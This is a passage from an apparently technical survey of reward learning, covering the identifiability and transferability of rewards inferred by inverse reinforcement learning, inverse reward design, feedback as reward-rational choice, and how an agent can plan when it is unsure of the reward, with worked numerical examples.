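Changing the discount factor causes the same problem. Suppose an agent can travel to its destination directly or through a stopover. We add 900 to the reward for reaching the stopover and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the second leg. At γ = 0.9, the discounted penalty is 900 and the changes cancel. At γ = 0.89, it is 890, so the stopover route gains 10. This problem applies to every environment in which actions affect what happens next.

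Transfer to new starting states is easier, because the changes in these examples cancel whichever state the agent starts in. This assumes that the demonstrator's policy is known in every state, including those she rarely visits.

The theorems about new dynamics and discount factors also assume that the reward can be any function and that the learning algorithm can return any reward that fits. A real algorithm may be biased toward simple rewards, which would exclude a bonus of 900 followed by a penalty of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the negative results may fail if we restrict the possible rewards. For example, if only one transition carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best, but such a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

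### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

So far we have assumed that the behaviour model is correct. Skalse and Abate also determine which mistakes in the model still allow an algorithm to find a suitable reward for the training environment.

| Model the algorithm assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
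| Maximal causal entropy | A wrong α, and others with no simple description | A wrong α |
| Optimality | None | None |

A wrong β does no harm because doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. An algorithm that assumes too small a β will infer rewards that are too large but in the right proportions. The optimality model is the least robust of the three, which is a reason to assume some noise even when the demonstrator is skilled.

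None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that, in the worst case, even a slightly wrong value fails to lead to similar policies, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023. However close the assumed discount factor is to the demonstrator's, no guarantee better than a STARC distance of 0.5 is possible, which corresponds to a 60-degree angle between the rewards. The same is true of the dynamics. The error can occur even if the agent never leaves the training environment. Studies of how people discount the future have produced a wide range of estimates.

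Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging by this measure. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 chooses between two routes. If the left route is worth 0.001 more to her, she takes it 50.025% of the time, and if it is worth 0.001 less, she takes it 49.975% of the time. The two rewards are opposites, with a STARC distance of 1, but it would take millions of observations to tell which reward she has. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness.

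The regret in the example is only 0.001 per choice. The STARC distance is large because it measures the loss relative to the reward at stake, which is very small between these routes. The same preference could cause far more regret in a test environment.

These worst-case results do not show how often such errors occur. But in experiments that Skalse and Abate cite, wrong behaviour models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them.

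### Demonstrations from several environments

A single demonstration on the dry grid would show whether the robot's reward is A or B. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) ask when two demonstrators with the same reward but different environments are enough to identify that reward. They assume that the reward depends on the state and the action but not on where the action leads, that both demonstrators follow the maximal causal entropy model, and that the agent knows their policies exactly.

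One demonstrator's policy π leaves one free number v(s) for each state. Once we choose these numbers, only one reward fits:

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

where S′ is the next state. The second demonstrator gives a similar formula with her own policy, dynamics and free numbers. Since both formulas must produce the same reward, we have one equation for each state and action, and two unknowns for each state. With 100 states and four actions, that makes 400 equations in 200 unknowns.

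Adding a constant to every reward never affects behaviour, so the demonstrators cannot reveal that constant. They determine everything else about the reward if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. This condition held for all 100 random examples that Rolland and colleagues generated, and for a 100-cell grid in which the two environments differed only in how often moves went astray. Two demonstrators in the same environment can also be enough if they discount future rewards at different rates.

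This method cannot infer the reward for some features of the world, however many demonstrators there are. If the weather changes independently of what anyone does, a bonus for calm days adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so it never affects behaviour. Leaving that bonus out of the inferred reward is harmless as long as the agent cannot influence the weather in the test environment either.

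An agent that will work in one particular test environment needs only the part of the reward that matters there. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the behavior of two demonstrators leads to an optimal policy in a third environment exactly when a demonstrator in that environment would add no information about the reward.

In a windy grid tested by Rolland and colleagues, demonstrations under four wind patterns could not identify the reward, but the reward inferred from them led to the optimal policy under a new pattern. In a model of a firm choosing how much to invest, the reward was also not fully identified, because the matrix used to test identification had rank 552 and needed rank 799. The condition for transfer still held in a new environment where productivity shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 in the training environments.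 When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features, they could recover the weights exactly.

### How different the environments must be

Real demonstrations give only an estimate of the demonstrator's policy, so the rank condition can be misleading. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two rooms, A and B. The demonstrator's true reward is 1 for each step she spends in room B. In one training environment, she ends up in room A with probability 0.75 whatever she does. In the other, the probability is 0.25 unless she takes one particular action in room A, which raises it slightly.

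The rank condition holds however small that action's effect is. But the demonstrator has almost no influence over where she goes, so the opposite reward explains her behaviour nearly as well. Suppose the agent works in a test environment where room A always leads to room B, and it can choose whether to stay in B. At γ = 0.9, with a random starting room, the best policy has a return of 9.5. An agent that optimises the opposite reward leaves B whenever it can, and its return is 5.

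Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measurement. In a given environment, some changes to the reward have no effect on the demonstrator's behaviour. These changes form a linear subspace, which is like a line or plane through the origin but usually has more dimensions. Principal angles measure how far one environment's subspace tilts away from another's.

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already chosen, until none are left. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward is invisible in both environments. If the second is also zero, some other change is invisible in both, and the rank condition fails. If the second is small but not zero, some other change is nearly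 invisible in both, as in the example of the two rooms.

Let ε̂ be a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour under the inferred reward, and let θ₂ be the second principal angle. In every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor,

regret ≤ ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

where η and σ are constants that depend on the bonus for unpredictability and on the size of the problem. Regret here includes that bonus as part of the return.

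The bound on regret depends on the angle because each demonstrator confines the inferred reward to a strip around the true one, and the inferred reward must lie where the two strips cross. The overlap is a small square if the strips cross at right angles, but a long, thin diamond if they are almost parallel, so the inferred reward can be far from the true one. The bound is 66 times larger at 10 degrees than at 90. Since the number of demonstrations required grows as 1/ε̂², reaching the 90-degree bound at 10 degrees would take more than 4,000 times as many.

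In a windy grid test, one demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased the second principal angle, and the inferred rewards then worked better both in a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions swapped.

The guarantee is very loose. With γ = 0.9, four actions, rewards of at most 1 and α = 1, two factors in the bound alone multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, and they leave open whether their conditions are necessary.

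They also have a guarantee for a single demonstrator, which applies to test environments that resemble the training environment:

regret ≤ (2/η) × max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max)

Here D is the largest distance between any two candidate rewards, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the two environments. This angle is small only when every change to the reward that is invisible in one environment is nearly invisible in the other. More data can shrink the first term inside the maximum but not the second.

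This does not contradict the finding that even a tiny change in the dynamics can make an inferred reward useless, because D limits the size of the rewards. In the example with rooms X and Y, the action gained 10 because c was 1,000. If c can be at most 2, the action gains at most 0.02. That may still be the whole difference in reward between the best and worst policies in the new environment, in which case the STARC distance can be large while the regret is small.

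Zhao and colleagues also prove guarantees for transfer to similar environments. For dissimilar ones, the choice of training environments matters, especially when demonstrations are hard to obtain. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present a method that first cycles through the available dynamics and then selects those that most reduce uncertainty about the reward. They prove that the inferred reward transfers to any dynamics, at a rate that does not depend on how many dynamics were available.

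### Learning from surprises

An agent may not need to know the reward in advance if somebody corrects its mistakes. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. The reward in each task consists of a part specific to that task, which the agent knows, and a part common to all tasks, which it has to learn. A self-driving car, for example, might know the reward for completing a parallel park but not how much its owner cares about boxing in the neighbouring cars.

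In each task, the agent proposes a policy. If the policy's regret is at most ε, the person is satisfied and the agent learns nothing. If the regret is larger, the policy counts as a surprise, and the person demonstrates the best policy. The tasks can come in any order, and an adversary may choose them.

Suppose the flight-booking assistant knows how Alice values price and stops, and that her penalty for night flights is between 0 and 32 dollars. It first assumes the midpoint, 16. A night flight is on sale for 10 dollars less than an otherwise identical day flight, and the assistant buys the day flight. Alice's penalty is really 3 dollars, so the regret is 7 dollars and she objects. Her preference for the night flight shows that the penalty is below 16, so the range becomes 0 to 16 and the assistant now assumes 8. Each surprise halves the range, so if Alice tolerates a regret of 1 dollar,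 there can be at most four surprises.

With d unknown numbers, the set of possible rewards is a region in d dimensions. The algorithm encloses it in an ellipsoid and acts on the reward c at the centre. Let θ be the true value of the unknown part and R the part specific to the task. Write μ* for the feature counts of the demonstrated policy and μ for those of the agent's. After a surprise, we know that

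(θ + R) · (μ* − μ) > ε and (c + R) · (μ* − μ) ≤ 0

The first inequality holds because the regret exceeded ε, and the second because the agent's policy was at least as good under its own estimate of the reward. Subtracting them removes R and leaves (θ − c) · (μ* − μ) > ε. The true reward must therefore lie on one side of a hyperplane through the centre. The algorithm discards the other side and draws a new ellipsoid around what remains.

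Every cut reduces the volume by at least a fixed proportion, and no cut removes rewards very close to the true one. The volume can't shrink forever, so the surprises must stop. If each unknown number lies between −1 and 1, and returns are on a suitable scale,

surprises ≤ 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the upper bound is about 1,065 surprises. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε) surprises. In their construction, the adversary asks about one unknown number at a time and sets the task's own reward so that the agent has an even chance of being wrong. The upper and lower bounds differ by roughly a factor of d.

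The agent needs so many demonstrations largely because it cannot design its own tasks. If it could, a binary search on the reward of every state at once would find each reward to within 0.01 after seven demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. If the person shows only one sample path after each mistake, rather than a complete policy, the upper bound on the number of demonstrations grows to the order of d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

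A guarantee is possible even though the dynamics can change in every task, because the setting avoids the earlier impossibility results in two ways. First, the unknown reward depends only on states or their features, and the discount factor stays the same, which excludes the hidden changes that made transfer fail. Second, the agent is free to make mistakes before it learns. An assistant that has never encountered a night flight may still be wrong about the penalty, and the bound only ensures that it will not keep making large mistakes of this kind. The bound counts a disastrous surprise the same as a minor one, and it relies on the person noticing every mistake larger than ε.

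Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, removes the need for anyone to judge the agent. In each round, the agent picks from a menu and then observes one of the best options, without learning whether its own choice was just as good. The algorithm keeps many candidate rewards, each with a weight and a tolerance. A candidate accepts an option if its value is within the tolerance of the best on the menu. The algorithm picks the option whose accepting candidates have the most weight in total. After the demonstration, it makes two changes:

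- it deletes every candidate that does not accept the demonstrated option;
- it doubles the weight of every candidate that accepts the demonstrated option but not the agent's own choice.

The total weight never rises, because the agent chose the option with the most support. But at each tolerance, some candidate close to the true reward always survives, and its weight doubles whenever the regret exceeds a corresponding threshold. Its weight cannot exceed the total, so the regret can exceed that threshold only a limited number of times. For linear rewards, the number of rounds with regret above ε is of order d log(1/ε), which matches the order of Amin and colleagues' lower bound.

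The total regret is at most of order d, even if the rounds go on forever. For ten features, with a weight vector of length at most 1 and options at most 2 apart, the total is less than 98. Earlier bounds for arbitrary menus grew either with the number of rounds or exponentially with d. Dewasurendra also proves that, on some problems, every algorithm has a total regret of at least d/2. If the demonstrations are not quite optimal, a variant of the algorithm adds only a multiple of the demonstrator's own total regret.

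The guarantee covers single choices, like buying a flight, not long sequences of actions. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with d, although an efficient version exists for rewards with one unknown parameter. Because the agent's choices come from a weighted vote, they may not be optimal for any single reward. The algorithm can keep total regret low without producing a reward that a designer could inspect or use to plan in another environment.

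## How an agent can infer the intended reward from the written one

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that an agent should treat writing a reward function as behavior too, and infer the intended reward from it. In their example, a robot must reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer tests it on a map of grass and dirt and writes a reward that works there. She never thinks of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and an agent that follows it literally may drive straight through lava it encounters later.

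The agent could instead consider which true rewards might have led a competent designer to write this proxy for this map. A true reward with a severe lava penalty explains the proxy as well as one with none, because both lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava. Inverse reward design (IRD) is the problem of finding the probability of each possible true reward, given the proxy and the training environment. It reverses the reward design problem, in which the designer knows the true reward and must choose a proxy.

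### The likelihood and Bayes' rule

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the better a proxy makes the agent behave in the training environment, as scored by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to write it. To turn this into a formula, let w be the weights of a possible true reward and ŵ the weights of the proxy. Let μ(ŵ) be the feature counts the agent would produce in the training environment by following ŵ. The true value of that behaviour is then w · μ(ŵ), and the probability that the designer writes ŵ, called its likelihood, is

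P(ŵ | w) = exp(β w · μ(ŵ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w), the normalising constant, is the sum of exp(β w · μ(w′)) over every proxy w′ she could have written. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

As with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, a designer with a larger β makes fewer mistakes. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, so the agent learns nothing from her choice. At β = 1 she is about 2.7 times as likely to write one proxy as another whose behaviour is worth one unit less.

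Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior:

P(w | ŵ) ∝ P(ŵ | w) × P(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before the agent reads the proxy, and ∝ means we rescale the results to add up to 1.

The proxy's weights affect these formulas only through the behaviour they produce in training. If the training map has no lava, two proxies that differ only in their lava weight, such as 0 and 1,000, lead to the same path and count as the same evidence.

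### A choice between two routes

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target. Route A crosses 6 squares of dirt, and route B crosses 4 squares, 3 of them grass. Each step gives a reward of -1. The designer can write a proxy with a large grass penalty, which makes the agent take A, or one with no grass penalty, which makes it take B. She writes the first.

The agent considers two possible true rewards, one in which grass costs nothing extra and one in which it costs 2 more per square. With β = 1, the likelihoods are:

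| True extra cost of grass | Value of route A | Value of route B | Probability of writing the proxy for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −4 | 0.119 |
| 2 | −6 | −10 | 0.982 |

The second likelihood is exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−10)), or about 0.982. If the two rewards are equally probable beforehand, the posterior probability that grass carries an extra penalty of 2 is 0.982 / (0.982 + 0.119), or about 0.89. With β = 0.1, it would be only 0.57, because a careless designer might well have written the proxy for A by mistake.

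Now suppose lava carries an extra penalty of either 0 or 100 per square, with equal probability and independently of the penalty for grass. Neither route contains lava, so this penalty doesn't affect either route's value, and the likelihoods stay the same. The agent's probability that the lava penalty is 100 therefore stays at 0.5 after it reads the proxy.

So the agent is now fairly confident about grass but just as unsure about lava as before. It has learned which weights the designer tested and which she didn't need to get right. An agent that takes the proxy reward literally can't make this distinction, so it trusts both weights equally. Whether the uncertain agent then avoids lava depends on its planning rule.

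An agent can remain uncertain about how a feature affects the reward even when that feature, unlike lava, appears in the training map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot with two sensors that always agree in training. If both detect grass, a penalty of 2 on one sensor's reading fits the evidence as well as a penalty of 2 on the other's, or 1 on each. The agent can learn the total penalty but not how to divide it between the sensors, which matters once they disagree.

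The size of a penalty can be uncertain too. The designer writes the proxy for A with a probability of almost 1 if the true extra penalty for grass is 10, and 0.982 if it is 2, so this map provides little evidence about which is correct. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, the designer therefore writes a separate proxy for each of several environments, and the agent multiplies the likelihoods. A second map might have a dirt route of 12 squares and the same grassy route. A proxy that favors the grassy route there has a likelihood of 0.88 if the extra penalty is 2 and practically zero if it is 10.

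All these numbers depend on β, which somebody has to choose. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimate it by giving people a known reward and observing how well their feedback fits it. They studied demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands rather than written rewards, but the method carries over. If no such data are available, they advise guessing low. In the two-route example, a designer who dislikes grass by 2 has a 0.018 probability of writing the wrong proxy at β = 1, but about two in a billion at β = 5. An agent that assumed β = 5 would therefore almost rule out her true reward after one such mistake.

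### The comparison with language

People routinely infer more from a sentence than it literally means. If someone says some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that not all of them are, since the speaker could have said "all". Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe IRD as the same reasoning applied to rewards.

The standard mathematical model of pragmatics, the Rational Speech Acts framework, has three levels. Suppose there are three apples and at least one is red.

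1. A literal listener goes by dictionary meanings. After hearing "some", he gives one, two and three red apples a probability of 1/3 each. After hearing "all", he is certain that there are three.
2. A speaker chooses her words with this listener in mind. If all three apples are red, "all" gives him the right answer with probability 1 and "some" with probability 1/3. If she picks phrases in proportion to these numbers, she says "some" a quarter of the time. With one or two red apples, she always says "some".
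3. A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice. After hearing "some", he gives three red apples a probability of 0.25 / (1 + 1 + 0.25), which is 1/9.

The literal listener corresponds to the literal agent, the speaker to the designer, and the pragmatic listener to an agent that performs inverse reward design (IRD). The main difference is that the speaker wants to be informative, whereas the designer wants good behaviour. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, remove this difference by modelling a speaker who chooses her words to maximise the listener's reward. When the listener knows which situations she has in mind, his inference is the same as IRD.

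Their example is a guide advising tourists who pick mushrooms. She can give an instruction, such as to pick the spotted red one, or a description, such as that blue mushrooms are bad. Her choice depends on her horizon H, the number of mushroom patches she expects the tourist to visit with her advice. She maximises

(1/H) × (reward in the patch at hand) + (1 − 1/H) × (expected reward in a later patch)

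With a horizon of H = 1, only the patch in front of the tourist matters, just as the designer in IRD considers only the training environment. With a longer horizon, the guide may also mention mushrooms that are not in this patch. If a far-sighted designer adds a lava penalty to her proxy even though the training map has no lava, she is telling the agent something important. A weakness of IRD is that its likelihood does not account for this information.

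A listener who doesn't know the horizon can infer it together with the reward, since instructions suggest a short horizon and descriptions suggest a long one. A companion paper, *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), tested this on 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 people. Literal interpretation earned an average of 0.79 per choice in later patches, and joint inference earned 0.94. When agents also learned by trial and error, their total regret after 25 choices was 12.14 without advice, 10.23 with literal interpretation and 9.55 with joint inference. In the paper's simulations, however, a listener who assumed that a short-sighted speaker was far-sighted did worse than a literal one.

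### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

In the two-route example, exp(β w · μ(ŵ)) equals exp(−6) whether or not w penalizes grass, because route A has no grass. All the evidence that the designer's choice gives about grass therefore comes from Z(w), which is smaller when w penalizes grass because the alternative is then worse.

Leaving out the normalising constant can also give the wrong answer. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) considers a robot arm that learns from a person whether to carry a cup horizontally or vertically. In its example, the reward for horizontal carrying is never above −5, while the reward for vertical carrying is never below about −1.6. If the person holds the cup perfectly horizontal, the correct probability that she wants it horizontal is 0.95, with β = 1 and equal priors. Without the constant it is 0.03,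 because the vertical reward is higher whatever she does. The constant corrects for this by comparing her action with the others she could have taken.

To calculate Z(w) exactly, the agent needs the feature counts for every proxy the designer could have written, and each set of feature counts requires solving a planning problem. If there are four weights with ten possible values each, the agent must solve 10,000 planning problems. If the weights can be any real numbers, the sum becomes an integral with no known formula.

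Standard sampling methods don't remove the difficulty. The Metropolis algorithm, which *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* uses, moves from one candidate reward to another with a probability that depends on the ratio of their posteriors. Factors common to both posteriors cancel, so the algorithm never has to compute the total over all possible true rewards. But Z(w) stays in the ratio because it differs between candidates. Statisticians call such problems doubly intractable.

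Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One is to draw a random sample of proxies w₁, w₂ and so on, and to add up only those:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β w · μ(w)) + Σ exp(β w · μ(wᵢ))

The term before the sum includes the candidate w itself as a proxy, which they found to help. (The published formula omits the exponential in this term, evidently by mistake.) For example, suppose the sample contains a single proxy, which leads to route A. Without the extra term, Z(w) would be the same whether or not grass is penalized, and the posterior probability that it is penalized would stay at 0.5. With the term, the agent also considers what it would do if grass carried no penalty, which is to take route B, and the posterior rises to 0.81, compared with an exact value of 0.89.

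This approximation is less precise because its result depends on which proxies are sampled, and covering the possibilities takes more samples as the number of weights grows. The extra term also requires solving a new planning problem for every candidate reward.

The other approximation replaces the possible proxies with possible trajectories, meaning paths the agent could take:

Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β

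where the sum runs over all trajectories ξ in the training environment and φ(ξ) lists the features along each. This turns IRD into inverse reinforcement learning. The agent works out what the proxy would make it do in training, pretends that the designer demonstrated this behaviour β times, and infers the reward from these imaginary demonstrations. A more trusted designer simply counts as having given more of them.

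This approximation is convenient because it can use existing algorithms, but it ignores the fact that the designer was choosing among rewards. In the two-route example with β = 1, it still gives the exact posterior of 0.89, because each route has its own proxy. If we add a third route of 5 dirt squares that neither proxy would make the agent take, the exact posterior stays at 0.89, because the designer could not have obtained that route. The approximation treats her as having passed up a better route, which makes her look less reliable, so its posterior falls to 0.75.

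Hoegerman and Losey analyse another shortcut, which replaces the sum over trajectories with its largest term. It becomes exact as β grows, because the best trajectory then outweighs all the others. For the horizontal cup at β = 1, it gives 0.83 instead of 0.95. They also adapt the Double Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which avoids estimating the constant. For each candidate reward, it generates an artificial demonstration that would be likely under that reward. Comparing this with the real demonstration makes the constants cancel. In simulations and user studies, the algorithm inferred rewards more accurately than the shortcuts did. They use it for demonstrations and corrections. To apply it to written rewards, the agent would have to generate artificial proxies, and checking how likely each one is would again require planning.

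### What the inference takes for granted

The agent has to know the training environment, meaning the situations the designer considered. If it is wrong about them, it can treat the proxy as evidence about something the designer never considered. Suppose the agent mistakenly thinks that route A crosses a square of lava. It doesn't know whether the penalty for lava is 0 or 10, but it knows that grass carries an extra penalty of 2. Since the designer wrote a proxy that leads to A, the agent concludes that lava is almost certainly harmless, and lowers its probability that the penalty is 10 from 0.5 to about 0.003.

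The designer may also misunderstand the environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe an agent with two buttons, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer has mixed up the buttons, so any reward she would approve makes the agent press the unsafe one. They conclude that no single true reward fits both the world as she imagines it and the real one, and that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design (IRD).

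That conclusion is too strong. The example works only if the reward depends on which button the agent presses. If the designer can reward being in the safe state, the same reward is correct in both worlds. IRD can also use the environment the designer had in mind if the agent knows what she believed. Mechergui and Sreedharan's method also assumes the agent knows this.

Their method infers which states the designer wants the agent to visit or avoid. Any state that every optimal policy visits in her imagined environment might be a goal, and any state that no optimal policy visits might be forbidden. The agent looks for a policy in the real environment that visits every possible goal and avoids every state that might be forbidden. If there is none, it asks her about particular states. On grids of up to 12 by 12 cells, it needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, and always less than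 four minutes of computation. They report that IRD often violated the designer's expectations in the same tests. But their version of IRD skipped the posterior and assigned high and low rewards to the candidate states, so the comparison is weak evidence about IRD itself.

The agent can infer the true reward only if it is among the rewards the agent considers, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. If the agent considers only rewards for steps and grass, it cannot be unsure about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the features were the red, green and blue values of the terrain's colour, probably no weighted sum of them would come close to the true reward. The agent needs features from which it can build a reward that penalises lava, though none of them has to be labelled "lava".

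The prior matters most where the designer has provided no evidence, because the posterior there equals the prior. If the agent starts out 99% sure that unfamiliar terrain is harmless, it is still 99% sure after IRD. A reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper asked what to do about the prior, while acknowledging that there could be no universal answer.

The likelihood assumes that the designer's mistakes are random rather than systematic, and that a mistake is less likely the more reward it loses. Suppose a designer copies a grass penalty from an old project whether or not she cares about grass. She would have written the same proxy for A in either case, so it isn't evidence of whether she cares, and the correct posterior is 0.5. The agent still arrives at 0.89. Writing more proxies with the same habit makes the error worse, because the agent treats each one as independent evidence.

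**The agent knows what else the designer could have written.** The two-route example had one proxy for each route. If she had chosen the same proxy from ten, with the same map, the posterior would depend on where the other nine led. If all nine led to B, her choice of the only one that leads to A would be strong evidence, and the posterior would be 0.98. If eight of them led to A and one to B, it would be 0.65.

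### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the IRD likelihood is one case of a more general formula. They treat each piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options. A grounding function translates each option into robot behaviour, so that a reward can score it, and the person is exponentially more likely to choose options with higher scores:

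P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option chosen, ψ is the grounding function, r is the true reward, and the sum runs over all options c′. If an option could lead to several trajectories, we use their average reward.

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
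| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory she could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Stay put from now on, or carry on as planned |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she could have given | Any trajectory that follows the instruction |
| Leaves a carpet untrodden | Every state the room could be in | Past behaviour that would have led to that state |
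| Writes a proxy reward | Every proxy she could have written | What the robot does in training with that proxy |

The common formula lets a robot combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, provided each piece depends only on the true reward. This can fill the gaps that a written reward leaves. After reading the proxy for route A, the robot still assigns a probability of 0.5 to lava carrying a penalty. Suppose it then heads across a square of lava towards a target worth 3, and the designer switches it off. If lava carries no penalty, switching the robot off loses 3 units of reward, and the designer would do so with probability 0.05 at β = 1. If the penalty is 10, switching it off saves 7 units, and the probability is 0.999. The robot's probability that lava carries a penalty therefore rises to 0.95.

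According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), reviewers initially questioned whether the framework was more than a literature review with a unifying theory, but eventually agreed that it helps to compare algorithms and kinds of feedback. They also liked the paper's new idea that the kind of feedback a person chooses is itself informative. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct its path instead.

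Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the options a person chooses from are often implicit, so the robot may be wrong about them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she hasn't noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. Similarly, a designer can overlook a better proxy.

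### Beyond weighted features and small maps

Bayes' rule does not require the true reward to be a weighted sum. Mindermann and colleagues point out that the possible true rewards can differ in form from the possible proxies. The designer can write a simple weighted sum while the agent considers more complicated true rewards, provided the agent can compute an approximate posterior over them. The practical obstacle is planning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a bottleneck. They suggest using agent models that plan approximately.

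Later work has made the inference faster, mostly for feedback other than written rewards. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) puts six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and comparisons, into Jeon and colleagues' framework. The closest to a written reward is a description that assigns a value to a particular kind of state and action. *Mavrl* (2026) also builds on the idea of feedback as a choice, and uses amortised variational inference, in which a neural network learns to produce an approximate posterior directly, without a long sampling run each time. The network learns one reward from all the feedback, with a separate likelihood for each type.

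In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a posterior over reward functions from the text a language model produces. They take pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from a model trained to be less toxic and one from the original model, and assume that the trained model's response usually has the higher reward. Each comparison involves two options, so the normalising constant has only two terms. They also treat a whole response as a single action, which removes the planning problem.

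The reward is still a weighted sum, but the features come from a neural network's numerical representation of the text. To keep the calculation manageable, Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior with an independent bell curve for each weight. With the two grass sensors, if the total penalty is known but not how to divide it, a larger weight on one sensor means a smaller weight on the other, and independent curves cannot represent this relationship.

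Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2026) try to infer the reward without a fixed model of the person. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, they observe that existing methods typically assume one specific model of behaviour, although people indicate their goals in many ways, from poorly planned actions to gestures meant only to communicate. They instead use supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples.

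*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a written reward, which it treats as a proxy for the intended one. The method trains a policy on the proxy and has a person compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy. It then changes the proxy only for transitions that wrongly received a high reward. This can work well when the proxy needs only a few corrections. Unlike IRD, the method produces a single repaired reward rather than a posterior. It can correct a mistake only after the mistake shows up in the trained policy's behavior.

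## How an agent can act while unsure of the reward

An agent that has inferred a posterior over true rewards still has to choose what to do, and knowing how unsure it is does not by itself lower its regret. The simplest approach is posterior-mean planning, in which the agent picks the policy with the highest average value across the possible rewards. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this average is

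E[w · μ(π)] = E[w] · μ(π)

where E is the average over the posterior. The right-hand side contains only the average weights, so the agent acts as if it were certain of them.

For a feature the designer never tested, such as lava, the posterior is the same as the prior. If that prior is centred on zero, the average weight is zero, and an agent that plans with the average treats lava exactly as a literal agent would if its proxy left lava out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with the average ignores the uncertainty they had worked hard to compute.

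Posterior-mean planning has a strong argument in its favour. Expected regret is the average of the best achievable values minus the average value of the agent's policy, and the agent can affect only the second term. Posterior-mean planning maximises that term, so no other rule has lower expected regret if the posterior is right. The case for caution depends on distrusting the posterior, or on considering one large loss worse than many small ones that add up to the same amount.

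### Three rules for crossing lava

Suppose crossing a patch of lava saves 3 points compared with a detour, and the lava itself is worth either +10 or −10 points with equal probability. The table shows each route's score relative to the detour.

| Route | Lava is worth +10 | Lava is worth −10 | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 13 | −7 | 3 | −7 | 7 |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

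An agent using posterior-mean planning crosses the lava. An agent using worst-case planning takes the detour, because that route has the highest minimum score. An agent using minimax regret chooses the route whose largest possible regret is smallest. It crosses, because the detour would have a regret of 13 if the lava were valuable.

If the lava is worth either 0 or −10 instead, crossing scores 3 or −7, for an average of −2. The largest regret is 7 for crossing and 3 for the detour. The agent now takes the detour under all three rules.

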